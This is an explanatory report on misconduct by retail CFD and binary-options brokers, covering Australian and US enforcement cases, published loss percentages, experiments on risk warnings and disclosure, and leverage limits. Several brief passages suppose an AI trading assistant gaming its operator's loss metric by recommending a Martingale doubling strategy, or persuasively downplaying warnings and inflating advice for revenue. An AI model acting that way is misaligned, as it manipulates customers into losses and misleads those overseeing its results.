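Account managers also recommended versions of the "Martingale" strategy, in which a customer with a losing position opens a second one twice as large. Suppose the first position loses $100 for every 1% fall, and the market has fallen by 1%. With the second position open, a rise of a third of 1% recovers the loss. If the market falls by another 1% instead, the total loss is $400, compared with $200 on the first position alone. The strategy often produces small recoveries, which may be why it persuades people, but it occasionally produces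 a very large loss.

The firms also offered bonuses that raised the balance in a client's account, which let the client hold bigger positions or keep losing ones open. But the client could not withdraw the bonus until they had opened a certain number of positions or a set time had passed.

AGM did not appear at the trial. OT and Ozifin, by then controlled by an administrator and liquidators, were represented. They mostly did not dispute what the account managers had said, but argued about what it amounted to in law.

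Justice Beach set the penalties in a second judgment, also called *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v AGM Markets Pty Ltd (in liquidation)* (2020). He ordered AGM to pay A$35 million and the two representatives A$20 million each. The total of A$75 million was less than the A$100 million ASIC had sought. Clients had lost about A$32 million, which the judge found had become the firms' revenue. He also ordered refunds of net deposits, the money clients had paid in and not got back. About 10,000 former clients qualified, but all three firms were in liquidation, so the refunds depended on how much money was left.

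### Union Standard, EuropeFX and TradeFred

The second Australian case involved a similar arrangement and larger sums. Union Standard held the licence, and EuropeFX and TradeFred were its representatives. Union Standard was the counterparty to every position that EuropeFX's customers opened, and it paid EuropeFX most of what they lost. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Union Standard International Group Pty Ltd* (2026) records that EuropeFX received A$55.5 million as its share of these losses between April 2019 and January 2020.

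EuropeFX outsourced almost all of its operations. A company in Belize recruited customers using false celebrity endorsements and misleading claims about automatic Bitcoin trading. A call centre in Israel supplied account managers, who earned commission on the money their customers deposited. The managers often began a call by reading a statement that they could not give personal advice, then told the customer what to trade. Justice Wigney took the disclaimer as evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules.

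Account managers assured customers that the firm's interests matched theirs, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds CFD issuers engaged in systemic unconscionable conduct* (2024). They pressed customers to trade with borrowed money and retirement savings, and discouraged or impeded withdrawals. When customers complained, the firm tried to keep them away from regulators and pressured them to accept small confidential settlements. Eight customers who gave evidence had lost between A$22,500 and about A$227,000 each.

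EuropeFX fought the case. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of its findings on liability, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Union Standard International Group Pty Ltd* (2024), lists evidence from eight former customers and two former employees, and hundreds of recordings and transcripts of calls. EuropeFX's lawyers cross-examined the customers, but the firm called none of its own managers or account managers. ASIC proved all but a relatively small number of the alleged instances of personal advice and false statements.

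Customers of EuropeFX and TradeFred lost more than A$83 million. EuropeFX argued that its misconduct had not caused all of its customers' losses, and Justice Wigney accepted that this might be true. He still attributed at least about A$50 million to the misconduct, out of the roughly A$58.7 million that ASIC said EuropeFX's customers had lost after 13 March 2019. People lose money on CFDs even without pressure from a salesperson, and he inferred the figure from how pervasive the misconduct was rather than from a comparison with customers who were left alone.

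Reports of this case often cite a figure of "95% to 99%", which should not be quoted as the proportion of customers who lost money. ASIC's 2024 release can be read as saying that up to 95% to 99% of customers lost money, but a misplaced full stop makes the sentence ambiguous. ASIC's 2026 release says that the firms profited from their customers' losses in up to 95% to 99% of cases. These are different measures, and the court's summary contains neither. The figure may instead describe how the firms divided the losses, though this is only a guess. The A$55.5 million paid to EuropeFX is about 95% of the A$58.7 million its customers lost over nearly the same period, and AGM's representatives were entitled to a similar share.

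In June 2026, Justice Wigney ordered Union Standard to pay A$156.7 million, EuropeFX A$114.1 million and TradeFred A$29.4 million, a total of A$300.2 million and a record for an ASIC case. EuropeFX had proposed paying about A$40 million. The judge also permanently barred EuropeFX from financial services and ordered it to refund its customers' net deposits.

The government will probably never collect most of the money. Union Standard and TradeFred were already insolvent, and ASIC conceded that EuropeFX, which had made very large payments to companies abroad, had far less than the penalty. Justice Wigney imposed the full amount anyway because Australian civil penalties exist to deter, and other firms will see the size of the penalty whether or not anyone pays it. Customers probably won't recover most of their money either. FX News Group's *Australia court* reported that Union Standard's clients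 and creditors had claimed about 45 times the money available to pay them.

### Who answers for the salespeople

In both Australian cases, the licence holder paid the largest penalty although its representatives had kept most of the customers' losses. Justice Wigney found that EuropeFX and TradeFred had acted as Union Standard's agents, within the authority they appeared to have, so their breaches also counted as Union Standard's. Of Union Standard's A$156.7 million penalty, A$143.5 million was for the two representatives' conduct.

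In its defence, AGM pointed to its contract with the company that supplied its account managers, which prohibited them from giving personal advice. Justice Beach held that this prohibition did not relieve AGM of responsibility for what the account managers did on its behalf. AGM also had a written compliance plan, and its employees listened to between five and ten recorded calls a week. He found these measures insufficient and set AGM's penalty higher than the others because, as the licence holder, it had a duty to supervise.

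The representatives could not shift the blame to Union Standard either. EuropeFX said it had relied on Union Standard for training and compliance, but the evidence showed that it had ignored Union Standard's repeated complaints about the account managers. Justice Wigney concluded that EuropeFX was unwilling to stop conduct that was making it so much money. Union Standard was still liable despite its complaints, because the representatives were acting as its agents.

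### When a sales call becomes advice

Australian law applies a two-step test to a broker's claim that its staff only explain the platform and leave the decisions to the customer. A statement is financial advice if it is a recommendation or opinion intended to influence a decision about a financial product, or if it could reasonably be taken that way. The advice is personal if the speaker considered the customer's goals, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect them to have done so.

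Justice Beach found that the account managers' statements met both parts of the test. Even urging a client to deposit more money was advice, because the client needed the money to open a position or keep one open. An account manager who had just looked through a client's bank account could not plausibly claim to know nothing about the client's finances.

IBTimes UK's *'I'm So Worried'* (2026) reported in December that a 65-year-old woman from Essex had lost her life savings of £58,000 trading with the broker Fortrade. She received £38,000 in 2025 after complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Fortrade denied giving her financial advice.

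The payment, about two thirds of her loss, does not show whether Fortrade's staff advised her, because a firm can pay compensation for other failings or to end a dispute. A press report of one complaint is also much weaker evidence than a judgment based on recorded calls. Under the Australian test, whether the staff advised her would depend on what they said to her and what they knew about her finances, regardless of what the broker called the conversation.

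### Lawful market-making and fraud

None of these cases establishes that a broker breaks the law merely by taking the other side of its customers' trades. Justice Beach described an unhedged book as one of four ways a CFD issuer may earn revenue, along with spreads, commissions and fees. Such a book can balance without hedging if customers betting on a rise hold positions as large as those betting on a fall. The losers then in effect pay the winners, and the broker keeps its charges.

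The CFTC likewise objected to what FXCM told customers, not to its old dealing desk. It found fraud because FXCM said it had no stake in customers' losses when it did, a reasonable customer would have wanted to know, and FXCM's staff knew the truth or were reckless about it. The same trades would not have supported that finding if FXCM had disclosed its stake.

The Australian courts applied a broader standard, "unconscionable conduct", judging whether a firm's behaviour as a whole fell far outside what society accepts in business. Justice Wigney counted EuropeFX's revenue from customer losses as one feature of its unconscionable system, along with its advertising, choice of customers, account managers' pay and handling of complaints. A firm's source of revenue can therefore count against it when the rest of its conduct is bad. ESMA went further than any of these decisions when it told firms,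 in its guidance, to avoid leaving all client trades unhedged.

### Signs that recur

Four warning signs appear repeatedly in these cases, though not in every one.

| Sign | FXCM | Yukom | AGM Markets | Union Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of the conflict | Website promised no conflict | Staff claimed to represent investors | Clients told the firm earned only if they did | Customers told that interests matched |
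| Staff paid on deposits | Not reported | Not reported | Cash incentives at OT | Commission on deposits |
| Obstructed withdrawals | Not reported | Staff misled investors about withdrawals | Conditions on withdrawing bonuses | Staff discouraged or impeded them |
| Choice of vulnerable customers | Not reported | Victims included retirees | Inexperienced clients with limited means | Advertising aimed at novices |

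The denial is the only sign that appears in all four cases. It is also the easiest to prove, because an investigator can compare what a firm told customers with its contracts and accounts. Saying nothing would have been safer for these firms, but customers do ask how a broker makes its money, and an honest answer might have lost the sale.

Paying salespeople based on deposits suits a broker that does not hedge its customers' trades. If customers can lose only what they pay in, their deposits are the most the broker can win from them, so a salesperson paid on deposits has nearly the same interest as the firm, even if nobody mentions losses. Withdrawals reduce the amount the firm can still win, which gives it a reason to obstruct them. Inexperienced customers are less likely to recognise these incentives, or to know that the account manager's advice is poor.

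These signs justify a closer look, whether the salesperson is a human or an AI assistant, but they do not prove that a firm profits when its customers lose. A fully hedged broker might also pay its staff based on deposits, to increase trading volume. A swindler who never places trades also has to obstruct withdrawals. Proving the conflict of interest requires evidence of who received the money when customers lost, such as AGM's revenue-sharing contracts or FXCM's invoices.

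### What case files cannot show

Court cases cover only firms that regulators caught and chose to pursue, so they are not evidence of how common such conduct is. Between December 2019 and May 2020, 64 to 66 Australian licence holders were reporting money held for retail derivatives clients. The two Australian cases concerned two licence holders and four representatives. The evidence within each case is also selective. ASIC picked the 41 AGM clients whose dealings it put before the court from roughly 10,000, so the count of 677 trading recommendations is not a measure of how often an ordinary client received one.

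ASIC has also reviewed the whole Australian CFD industry. In January 2026 it announced the return of nearly A$40 million to more than 38,000 retail investors, an average of about A$1,000 each. The review led firms to improve how they defined their target customers, screened new ones and monitored trading results. Failings extended beyond the firms in court, though weak screening is much less serious than an instruction to "kill your customers".

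The cases are also poor evidence about causes. EuropeFX profited from most of its customers' losses, but it also paid its account managers on deposits, gave them almost no training and answered to people overseas. A hedged broker with the same pay scheme might have produced very similar calls. To separate these influences, we would need to compare brokers that hedge differently but have similar customers and pay, and there are no case files on honest brokers with unhedged books. FXCM is the closest the cases come to showing the effect of a firm's own financial interest without pushy salespeople. The CFTC found favouritism in how FXCM routed orders and years of concealment, but no pressure on customers to trade.

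The cases could also understate the problem. FXCM's arrangement lasted more than four years, even though an anonymous forum user had described it publicly and the National Futures Association had asked about it directly. A firm that kept its profit-sharing out of its invoices and emails would have been even harder to catch.

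## What published loss figures show, and whether warnings work

Court cases describe a few firms in detail, but figures on customers' losses cover whole companies and countries. Regulators have collected trading results from brokers. CFD providers in the EU and the UK must also publish a loss percentage, the share of their retail accounts that lost money over a set period. Providers must include it in a risk warning because regulators want customers to see it before they trade.

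### How many customers lose, and how much

Before restricting CFDs in 2018, ESMA drew on studies by national regulators. In these studies, 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money, and the average loss per customer ranged from €1,600 to €29,000. Because these are averages, some customers must have lost more than €29,000.

The Australian figures are more detailed. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) gives results for 195,386 retail clients in the financial year that ended in June 2024.

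| Retail clients | Number | Share | Result after fees | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | 133,674 | 68.4% | −A$458.0 million | A$73.3 million |
| Made money | 57,183 | 29.3% | +A$172.3 million | A$26.5 million |
| Broke even | 4,529 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |

The losing clients lost A$458 million in total, an average of about A$3,430 each. Subtracting the winners' gains leaves a net loss of about A$286 million for retail clients as a group, or A$1,460 per client. Fees account for A$100 million of the net loss. The other A$186 million went to the brokers or the firms they hedged with, but ASIC does not say how much went to each.

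Fees turned a profit into a loss for 5% of clients. Clients who traded more were more likely to lose. Among those with up to five positions a month, 59% lost money before fees and 64% after. Among those with more than 50, the shares were 70% and 76%. The share rises even before fees, so fees can't be the whole explanation. Heavy traders may choose worse trades, or repeating an unfavourable bet may make an overall loss more likely.

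Loss rates also varied by product. Of the 8,079 retail clients who traded CFDs on options, 85% lost money on them, while 60% of clients who traded CFDs on share indices lost money on those. An option already magnifies price movements, and a CFD on an option adds further leverage. ASIC wrote that it was unclear who CFDs on options were appropriate for.

### How a provider calculates its percentage

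Every three months, a provider calculates the share of retail accounts that lost money on CFDs over the previous 12 months. For each account, it adds up the gains and losses on CFDs, including those on open positions, and subtracts all charges. If the total is negative, the account counts as having lost money. The provider divides the number of losing accounts by the number that held a CFD at any time in the period.

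Suppose a customer deposits €2,000, makes €300 on closed trades, is €350 down on an open one and pays €20 in charges. The total is −€70, so this counts as a losing account. Deposits, withdrawals and profits on ordinary shares held in the same account don't count towards the total. A new provider without a year of results has to use ESMA's range of 74% to 89% instead of its own figure.

The EU rules also require the warning to be prominent and in a font at least as large as the main one around it, according to Better Regulation's *Annex II Risk warnings* (2018), which reproduces the EU text.

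ASIC's 68% is not directly comparable with the European percentages, because ASIC counted clients instead of accounts and its table covers only closed trades. Investors often sell winning positions quickly and hold on to losing ones, so ASIC's count may miss some clients who are losing money overall.

### What the percentage leaves out

In the published percentage of losing accounts, an account that lost €1 counts the same as one that lost €50,000, so a dangerous way of trading can look safe. Suppose a customer bets €10 at even odds and doubles the stake after each loss, stopping after a win or six losses in a row. They win €10 in 63 cases out of 64 and lose €630 in the remaining one. If every customer of a broker does this up to 20 times a year, and quits after a €630 loss, about 27% of accounts finish the year behind. That percentage would be far lower than any in ESMA's range, yet customers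 as a group would have gained nothing, even with no charges. The account managers at AGM Markets recommended a similar strategy. An AI assistant that an operator tuned to lower its loss percentage might learn to recommend it too.

The 12-month window also leaves out some losses. An account drops out of the figure once a year has passed since its last trade, though one closed partway through the period should still count, because the calculation excludes only accounts that held no CFD during it. ASIC found that two thirds of the new retail clients who began trading in the first quarter of the financial year had stopped by the last quarter. A customer who stays can also lose €5,000 one year, make €100 the next and count as a winner in the second year's figure. The share of customers who lose over their whole time with a broker may therefore be higher than the share who lose in a typical year.

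The loss percentage a broker publishes covers only retail accounts. In 2025, the FCA warned that some firms were encouraging retail clients to become "elective professional" investors, who have fewer protections. The accounts of clients who switched would presumably no longer count towards the percentage. In Australia, where the nearest equivalent is a wholesale client, 8,402 wholesale clients lost A$738 million in the 2024 financial year, an average of almost A$88,000. They made up a small fraction of all losing clients but lost more in total than the retail clients did.

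The figure also depends on the market. The share of profitable accounts was slightly lower in the first month of ESMA's restrictions than a year earlier. According to LeapRate's *ESMA admits*, ESMA attributed this to soaring cryptocurrency prices in August 2017, which had made that month unusually good for customers.

A loss percentage does not show what customers would otherwise have done with their money. Someone who would have left it in a savings account is worse off by their whole trading loss, but someone who would have taken it to a casino may not be. Different brokers also attract different people. Of the new Australian clients who came through paid online advertising, 74% lost money, compared with 50% of those referred by introducing brokers, though only 437 clients were in the second group. An AI assistant could likewise have a high loss percentage because it attracts beginners,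 or a low one because it attracts cautious people. To find out whether its advice costs customers money, an investigator would need to compare its users with similar customers who traded without it.

### Two brokers with the same percentage

Two hypothetical brokers, Alder and Birch, have 1,000 retail accounts each. At both, 750 accounts lose €4,000 each and 250 gain €4,000 each, so both publish a loss percentage of 75%. Customers at each broker lose €2 million overall, including €800,000 in charges. Alder hedges every trade and, ignoring hedging costs, earns only the charges. Birch hedges nothing and earns the full €2 million.

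| | Alder (hedged) | Birch (unhedged) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss percentage | 75% | 75% |
| Broker's income | €0.8 million | €2 million |
| Income if each losing account lost €1,000 more | €0.8 million | €2.75 million |

If the losing customers lost more on the same number of trades, Birch would earn another €750,000 and Alder would earn nothing extra, but both would still publish a loss figure of 75%. A customer comparing the two warnings could not tell which broker had a reason to give bad advice.

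Even if Birch's loss figure fell to 70% because it had attracted more skilled customers, the firm would still profit from each loss.

The percentage of accounts that lose money shows little about a firm's income. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* puts that percentage at 76% for Plus500, against about 68% at IG and CMC Markets and more than 81% at Swissquote. But the Plus500 group made a small net loss on customers' trading positions in 2025 and earned its money from charges. The two figures may cover different customers and periods, but they are compatible, because the quarter of accounts that win can gain enough to offset the trading losses of the rest.

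### Whether customers see the warning

*Trading is a losing game* audited the demo versions of the 14 most popular CFD apps in the UK, selected in late 2023, and found 57 risk warnings. Of these, 18 (31.6%) did not meet the FCA's standards because they left out the loss percentage. Another six included the percentage but lacked other required wording.

The 31.6% is a share of warnings, not apps, so an app with many warnings counts for more. The position of the warnings may matter just as much. Only five of the 14 apps had one in their main tabs, where users would see it most easily, and two had none anywhere the researchers checked. A quarter of the warnings were in smaller type than the text around them. Customers with real accounts might see different screens, but many beginners start with a demo account.

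In the week after the researchers signed up, the apps sent 77 emails and 60 notifications. The emails contained 101 warnings, of which three quarters were in smaller type than the main text and only four were at the top. The lessons on trading strategy that the researchers sampled presented success as a matter of practice and self-control, which gives a reader who has noticed the loss percentage a reason to think it applies to less disciplined people. An assistant inside the app could give users the same impression in conversation, and more persuasively, without changing the official warning.

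When an advertising platform limited the number of characters, ESMA allowed brokers to shorten the warning to the share of retail CFD accounts that lose money, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Renews CFDs Restrictions for Retail Clients*. The advertisement then had to link to a page with the full text.

### What people learn from warnings

*The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products* (Mullett, Smart and Stewart, 2018) is the closest test of CFD warnings. British internet users answered questions about CFDs before and after seeing a fictional product, first in a social media advertisement and then on a web page. Compared with the kind of warning then in use, a proposed new warning on the web page improved their answers on two of three measures of understanding and made no difference on the third. Changing the advertisement's warning as well brought no further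 benefit. The study measured what people understood and thought of the product, so it doesn't show whether they would have traded less.

Mullett and the same two colleagues ran ten experiments for *Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby?* (2018), using simulated tweets about ten kinds of financial product, including CFDs. In one, with 205 participants, they rewrote the warnings in plainer words. They estimated that a plainer warning on the web page raised the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. A plainer warning in the tweet had no clear effect. Adding the label "FCA warning" to a tweet's warning reduced understanding.

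In the last two experiments, each participant had to find a product for a described situation, and only one type was suitable. Participants were 7% to 14% less likely to choose that type when the tweets carried warnings. The warnings made people less inclined to click, so they learned less about the products. This may not be a bad thing for CFDs, since people who don't click on the advertisement are less likely to lose money. But short warnings seem to work by putting people off, which can also deter them from suitable products.

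The FCA then ran larger experiments on other high-risk investments. Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*, showed 14,250 people mock advertisements for shares and for either crowdfunding or cryptoassets. Some saw the usual small-print line that their capital was at risk. Others saw larger warnings on a red background, most of which said they could lose all their money and linked to a short explanation. The warnings with new wording raised the share of correct answers about risk by 6 to 10 percentage points. For cryptoassets, enlarging the old warning and putting it on a red background without changing its wording had no effect.

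A strong warning on one product can apparently make products shown beside it look safer. When the crowdfunding advertisement carried one of the new warnings, the proportion of people who gave the ordinary shares next to it a risk score of at least six out of ten fell from 59% to as low as 46%. If this also happens in trading apps, a strong warning on CFDs might push some customers towards another risky product that the same broker offers with a milder warning.

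Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing wisely*, found a similar improvement in understanding with mini-bonds, which are loans that members of the public make directly to businesses. In two experiments with 1,901 participants, people who saw a new warning were also slightly less likely to choose mini-bonds or cryptoassets over a savings account. But the researchers cite a 2019 review by the Dutch and Australian regulators, which concluded that disclosures often don't change what consumers do.

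### Whether they choose differently

Delias and colleagues asked participants to advise an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 towards a house deposit. About 80% of those shown the old warning recommended putting some of the money into crowdfunding. The most effective new warning, which told readers it was all right to be scared, cut that share by 16 percentage points and the average recommended sum by £499. More than 60% of people still recommended crowdfunding after reading that their friend could lose everything, though most of them suggested investing only a small part of the savings.

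A Canadian trial shows more clearly that understanding and behaviour do not always change together. CIRO, Canada's investment self-regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team gave 2,991 people an imaginary $10,000 to invest (*Enabling DIY investors to make more informed, deliberate decisions*, 2026). Participants could open accounts for cryptoassets, for options and for trading with borrowed money. Everyone saw a standard disclosure. One group then saw a warning that gave possible losses in dollars, another was given a box to tick confirming that they accepted the risks, and a third was given a short quiz. The table gives the results for options.

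| Group | Opened an options account | Answered the options question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disclosure only | 56.8% | 22.9% |
| Losses in dollars | 45.7% | 24.3% |
| Box to tick | 56.9% | 31.2% |
| Quiz | 40.3% | 25.7% |

People who ticked the box knew the most about options afterwards but opened just as many accounts. Those who saw losses in dollars scored almost no better on the test, but they opened fewer accounts. Across all three products, the dollar warning and the quiz each reduced the number of accounts opened by 16% and the amount invested in high-risk products by 10% to 11%. The effect was smallest for cryptoassets, the most familiar product. CIRO saw no effect among people who described themselves as aggressive investors, but there were very few of them.

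The quiz result needs some caution, because 30% of people assigned the quiz dropped out, against 19.5% of those given the standard disclosure, and the quiz may have driven away those keenest to trade. But even if all the extra dropouts would have opened an options account, losing them would have lowered the share opening one in the quiz group only to about 50%, and the actual share was 40%. Dropouts could therefore explain less than half of the difference between the groups.

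A second FCA experiment also casts doubt on tick boxes. In *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) showed 4,008 people a page of questions and answers about risk, which in some versions included boxes to tick or fill in. Understanding improved mainly because of the questions and answers, and the boxes added little.

Extra steps had a larger effect in a third experiment, in which 8,094 people were asked whether they would certify themselves as wealthy or experienced enough to buy restricted investments. In a separate survey, about 16% of people reported meeting the criteria, but more than half of those given the standard form certified themselves. Asking people to choose which criteria they met and to write a line of supporting evidence lowered that share, although it stayed well above 16%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that people find it harder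 to make a false claim when they have to write it out, or that the form became more tedious. Under either explanation, people could have changed what they did without learning anything about the investment.

Repeating a warning may also help. Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2021), in *The salience of Informed Risk*, gave 177 Italian business students a choice between playing a set of lotteries and taking a small sum to stay out. With no warning, 19.5% opted out, compared with 12.5% of those warned once at the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a warning followed every choice, 38.5% opted out. The researchers assigned students to groups by surname, and those who saw repeated warnings also got repeated chances to change their minds, so the warnings may not explain the whole effect.

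Leaving may not have been wise, because the prizes appear to follow a standard design in which even the worst lottery pays about 12 units on average, compared with 10 for staying out. Frequent warnings can scare people away from good bets as well as bad ones. CFDs offer fewer good bets to miss, so the case for repeating warnings about them is stronger.

In all of these experiments, the investments were imaginary or the stakes were small, and participants made their choice within minutes of the warning. Real customers risk their own savings, which could make them more attentive, but they may also see the same warning hundreds of times. CIRO's focus groups described standard pop-ups as wallpaper. More evidence may come from *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms*, a trial with 4,000 planned participants that received ethical approval at the University of Nottingham in October 2025.

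### Telling customers about the conflict

The experiments so far tested warnings about risk. The standard EU warning also covers only risk, since the provider states how many accounts lose money but not who gains. To disclose its conflict of interest, an unhedged broker would have to tell customers something like "we take the other side of your trades and earn more when you lose".

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of disclosure. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the participant's estimate was accurate, others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates inflated their suggestions more when participants were told about this incentive than when they were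 not. Participants allowed for some bias but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, as in cheap-talk models. Advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The second explanation may not apply to an AI assistant, which has no conscience to ease. The first might apply if the operator trains the assistant to increase revenue and customers who have read the disclosure respond only to stronger recommendations.

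Not all later experiments have found the same harm. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) summed up their result in the title *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to take the advice, partly because refusing would signal distrust. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. It may also be weaker with an AI assistant, since customers may worry less about offending a program than a person.

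Disclosure may do more good by changing what advisers do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A broker that had to publish how much it earned from customers' trading losses might similarly hedge more. But FXCM kept its incentive and told customers it had none, so someone would have to check brokers' accounts to enforce such a rule.

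## What happened after leverage limits and bans

Since 2016, regulators in several countries have restricted how brokers can sell CFDs to retail customers and banned most binary options. Regulators call these orders product interventions. They go further than warnings and disclosures, which leave the product unchanged.

### Five conditions for selling CFDs

From August 2018, brokers in the EU could sell CFDs to retail customers only under five conditions (ESMA, 2018). One was a cap on leverage, which was lower for assets whose prices usually move more. The table shows how far the price must move against a customer with no spare cash before the broker has to close the position.

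| Asset | Highest leverage | Move that triggers close-out |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, main share indices | 20:1 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 5% |
| Shares and other assets | 5:1 | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 25% |

The close-out rule, set at 50% of the initial margin, applied to the whole account, so a profit on one position could keep a losing one open.

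Negative balance protection, which keeps a customer from owing the broker money, helps a few people a great deal but has little effect on total losses. ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021) found that in the year before Australia's rules began, accounts with negative balances had lost about A$51 million more than they held. Brokers forgave some of this debt. Retail accounts together lost a net A$1.49 billion that year.

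The fourth condition stopped brokers from offering bonuses and other benefits for trading, like those AGM Markets used to keep clients' positions open. It exempted information and research tools, which might include some AI assistants. The fifth required brokers to give the risk warning with the percentage of their client accounts that lost money.

None of the five conditions changed who took the other side of a trade. A broker with an unhedged book still earned what its customers lost. With less leverage, a deposit usually lasted longer, so the broker had less to gain from each bad trade.

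### Why regulators banned binary options outright

Leverage limits and protection against further debt would do little for someone buying a binary option, because the customer pays the whole stake at the start and can't owe more later. ESMA blamed the harm from CFDs largely on excessive leverage, but blamed the harm from binary options on their built-in expected loss and the seller's conflict of interest.

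A regulator could have required better payouts instead. In ASIC's example of a $100 bet at even odds, the seller would have to pay $100 on a win rather than $80. But the seller would then earn nothing on average unless it charged a separate fee, and the customer would be paying that fee to gamble at even odds. A CFD has more legitimate uses, such as letting someone who owns shares take a short position to offset a fall in their price.

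| Date | Place | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Israel | Ban on selling binary options to Israelis |
| October 2017 | Israel | Law against selling them to anyone, including customers abroad |
| December 2017 | Canada | Ban in most provinces on selling individuals binary options lasting under 30 days |
| July and August 2018 | EU | Binary options ban, then CFD restrictions |
| April and August 2019 | UK | Permanent binary options ban, then CFD restrictions |
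| January 2021 | UK | Ban on selling crypto derivatives to retail customers |
| March and May 2021 | Australia | CFD restrictions, then binary options ban |

Israel's first ban still allowed companies such as Yukom to sell to foreigners, and the 2017 law banned those sales too. ESMA could impose its measures for only three months at a time, so it kept renewing them until 2019. By then, national regulators were replacing them with permanent rules.

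### Australia before and after

Australia has applied the same leverage caps and close-out level as the EU since 29 March 2021, under an order that also requires negative balance protection and bans inducements. ASIC (2022) compared the order's first six months with the year before. Retail accounts' net losses fell from an average of A$372 million a quarter to A$33 million, the number of losing accounts fell by 51%, and close-outs fell by 87%.

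The earlier year was unusual, however, because it began in April 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. The table uses ASIC's quarterly figures to show net losses alongside the full value of the CFDs that retail customers opened, including the part covered by leverage.

| Quarter | Net loss | Value of CFDs opened | Net loss per A$1 million opened | Accounts losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
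| April–June 2020 | A$594 million | A$4.7 trillion | A$126 | 68% |
| July–September 2020 | A$561 million | A$4.8 trillion | A$117 | 66% |
| October–December 2020 | A$88 million | A$3.7 trillion | A$24 | 59% |
| January–March 2021 | A$243 million | A$2.7 trillion | A$90 | 63% |
| April–June 2021, under the order | A$22 million | A$0.66 trillion | A$34 | 50% |

The first two quarters account for more than 75% of the losses in the baseline year. Without them, losses average A$166 million a quarter, and the fall to A$22 million is still more than 85%. Losses rose in the next quarter, July to September 2021. The six-month average implies that they were about A$44 million, if ASIC did not revise its first figure.

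The net loss per A$1 million of CFDs was lower under the order than in three of the four earlier quarters, but higher than in the other one. Customers therefore seem to have lost less mainly because they took much smaller positions. A leverage cap is supposed to work this way, so the result counts in the order's favour, but it doesn't show that customers chose better trades.

Some of the trading may have moved elsewhere. Between the last quarter before the order and the first quarter under it, the number of active foreign retail accounts fell from about 339,000 to 212,000, while the number of Australian ones fell from 166,000 to 146,000. Multiplying these numbers by the average value traded per account suggests that foreign customers accounted for almost two thirds of the fall in trading. Six of ten brokers that ASIC surveyed had moved about 50,000 foreign clients to offshore subsidiaries,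 mostly in countries without similar restrictions. Any losses those clients made afterwards no longer appeared in the Australian figures.

The results for Australian customers alone are more convincing. The share of their retail accounts with at least one close-out fell from 22% to 8% between the same two quarters. Brokers had reclassified some retail customers as wholesale clients, whom the order doesn't cover, and these may have been the riskier traders. About 8,000 more Australian wholesale accounts were active than a year earlier. Even if all of them had been retail accounts that had a close-out, counting them as retail would raise the share only from 8% to 13%.

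ASIC also compared retail accounts with wholesale accounts. The share of retail accounts losing money fell by 13 percentage points from the previous quarter, while the wholesale share stayed at 63%. This "difference-in-differences" method removes the effect of market changes that affect both groups equally. But active wholesale accounts had increased from 1,357 to 12,328 in a year, and ASIC believed that most of the new ones were reclassified retail accounts. The comparison group had therefore changed almost completely, partly because of the order. The comparison still supports ASIC's conclusion, but less strongly than one with a stable group would.

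### Losses several years later

The improvement in the first months may not have lasted for the clients who remained. In the year to June 2024, retail clients lost a net A$286 million, or about A$71 million a quarter. This was 81% below the quarterly average before the order, but the number of active retail clients had fallen by 79%. The net loss per active client was therefore about A$650 a quarter, compared with roughly A$730 before the order.

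These two figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier one measures the change in each account's value, including open trades, while the later one counts clients and includes only their closed trades. In addition, most customers before the order were foreigners, who traded smaller amounts on average than Australians. The rough match is therefore not evidence that the order stopped working, but the fall in total losses is not good evidence that the remaining customers were much better off.

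The share of customers who lose money has probably changed little. In 2017, brokers told ASIC that over 12 months, 63% of clients had lost money on currency CFDs and 72% on other CFDs. In the 2024 financial year, 68% of retail clients lost money. The 50% recorded just after the order began covers only three months, and people who make bets that lose on average are more likely to be behind after a year than after three months.

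### A stronger test in the United States

In October 2010, the CFTC capped leverage for retail currency traders in the United States at 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) compared American and European traders before and after the change. Both groups traded the same currencies in the same market conditions, but the cap applied only to the Americans.

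The cap reduced trading volume by 23%. It cut the losses of traders who had used high leverage by 40%, or 18 percentage points a month. By those figures, these traders would have lost about 45% of their money each month without the cap, so many would still have emptied their accounts under the cap, but more slowly. Brokers' operating capital fell by 25%, but the gap between their buying and selling prices did not widen relative to the comparison group, so they don't appear to have made up for the lost business by charging more per trade.

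This study is better evidence than ASIC's because traders trying to avoid the rule were not moving into its comparison group. The study's trading records came from members of a social network for currency traders, who may not be typical. The American limit was also looser than the later European and Australian ones, so the study can't show the additional effect of a 30:1 cap.

### Customers moved outside the rules

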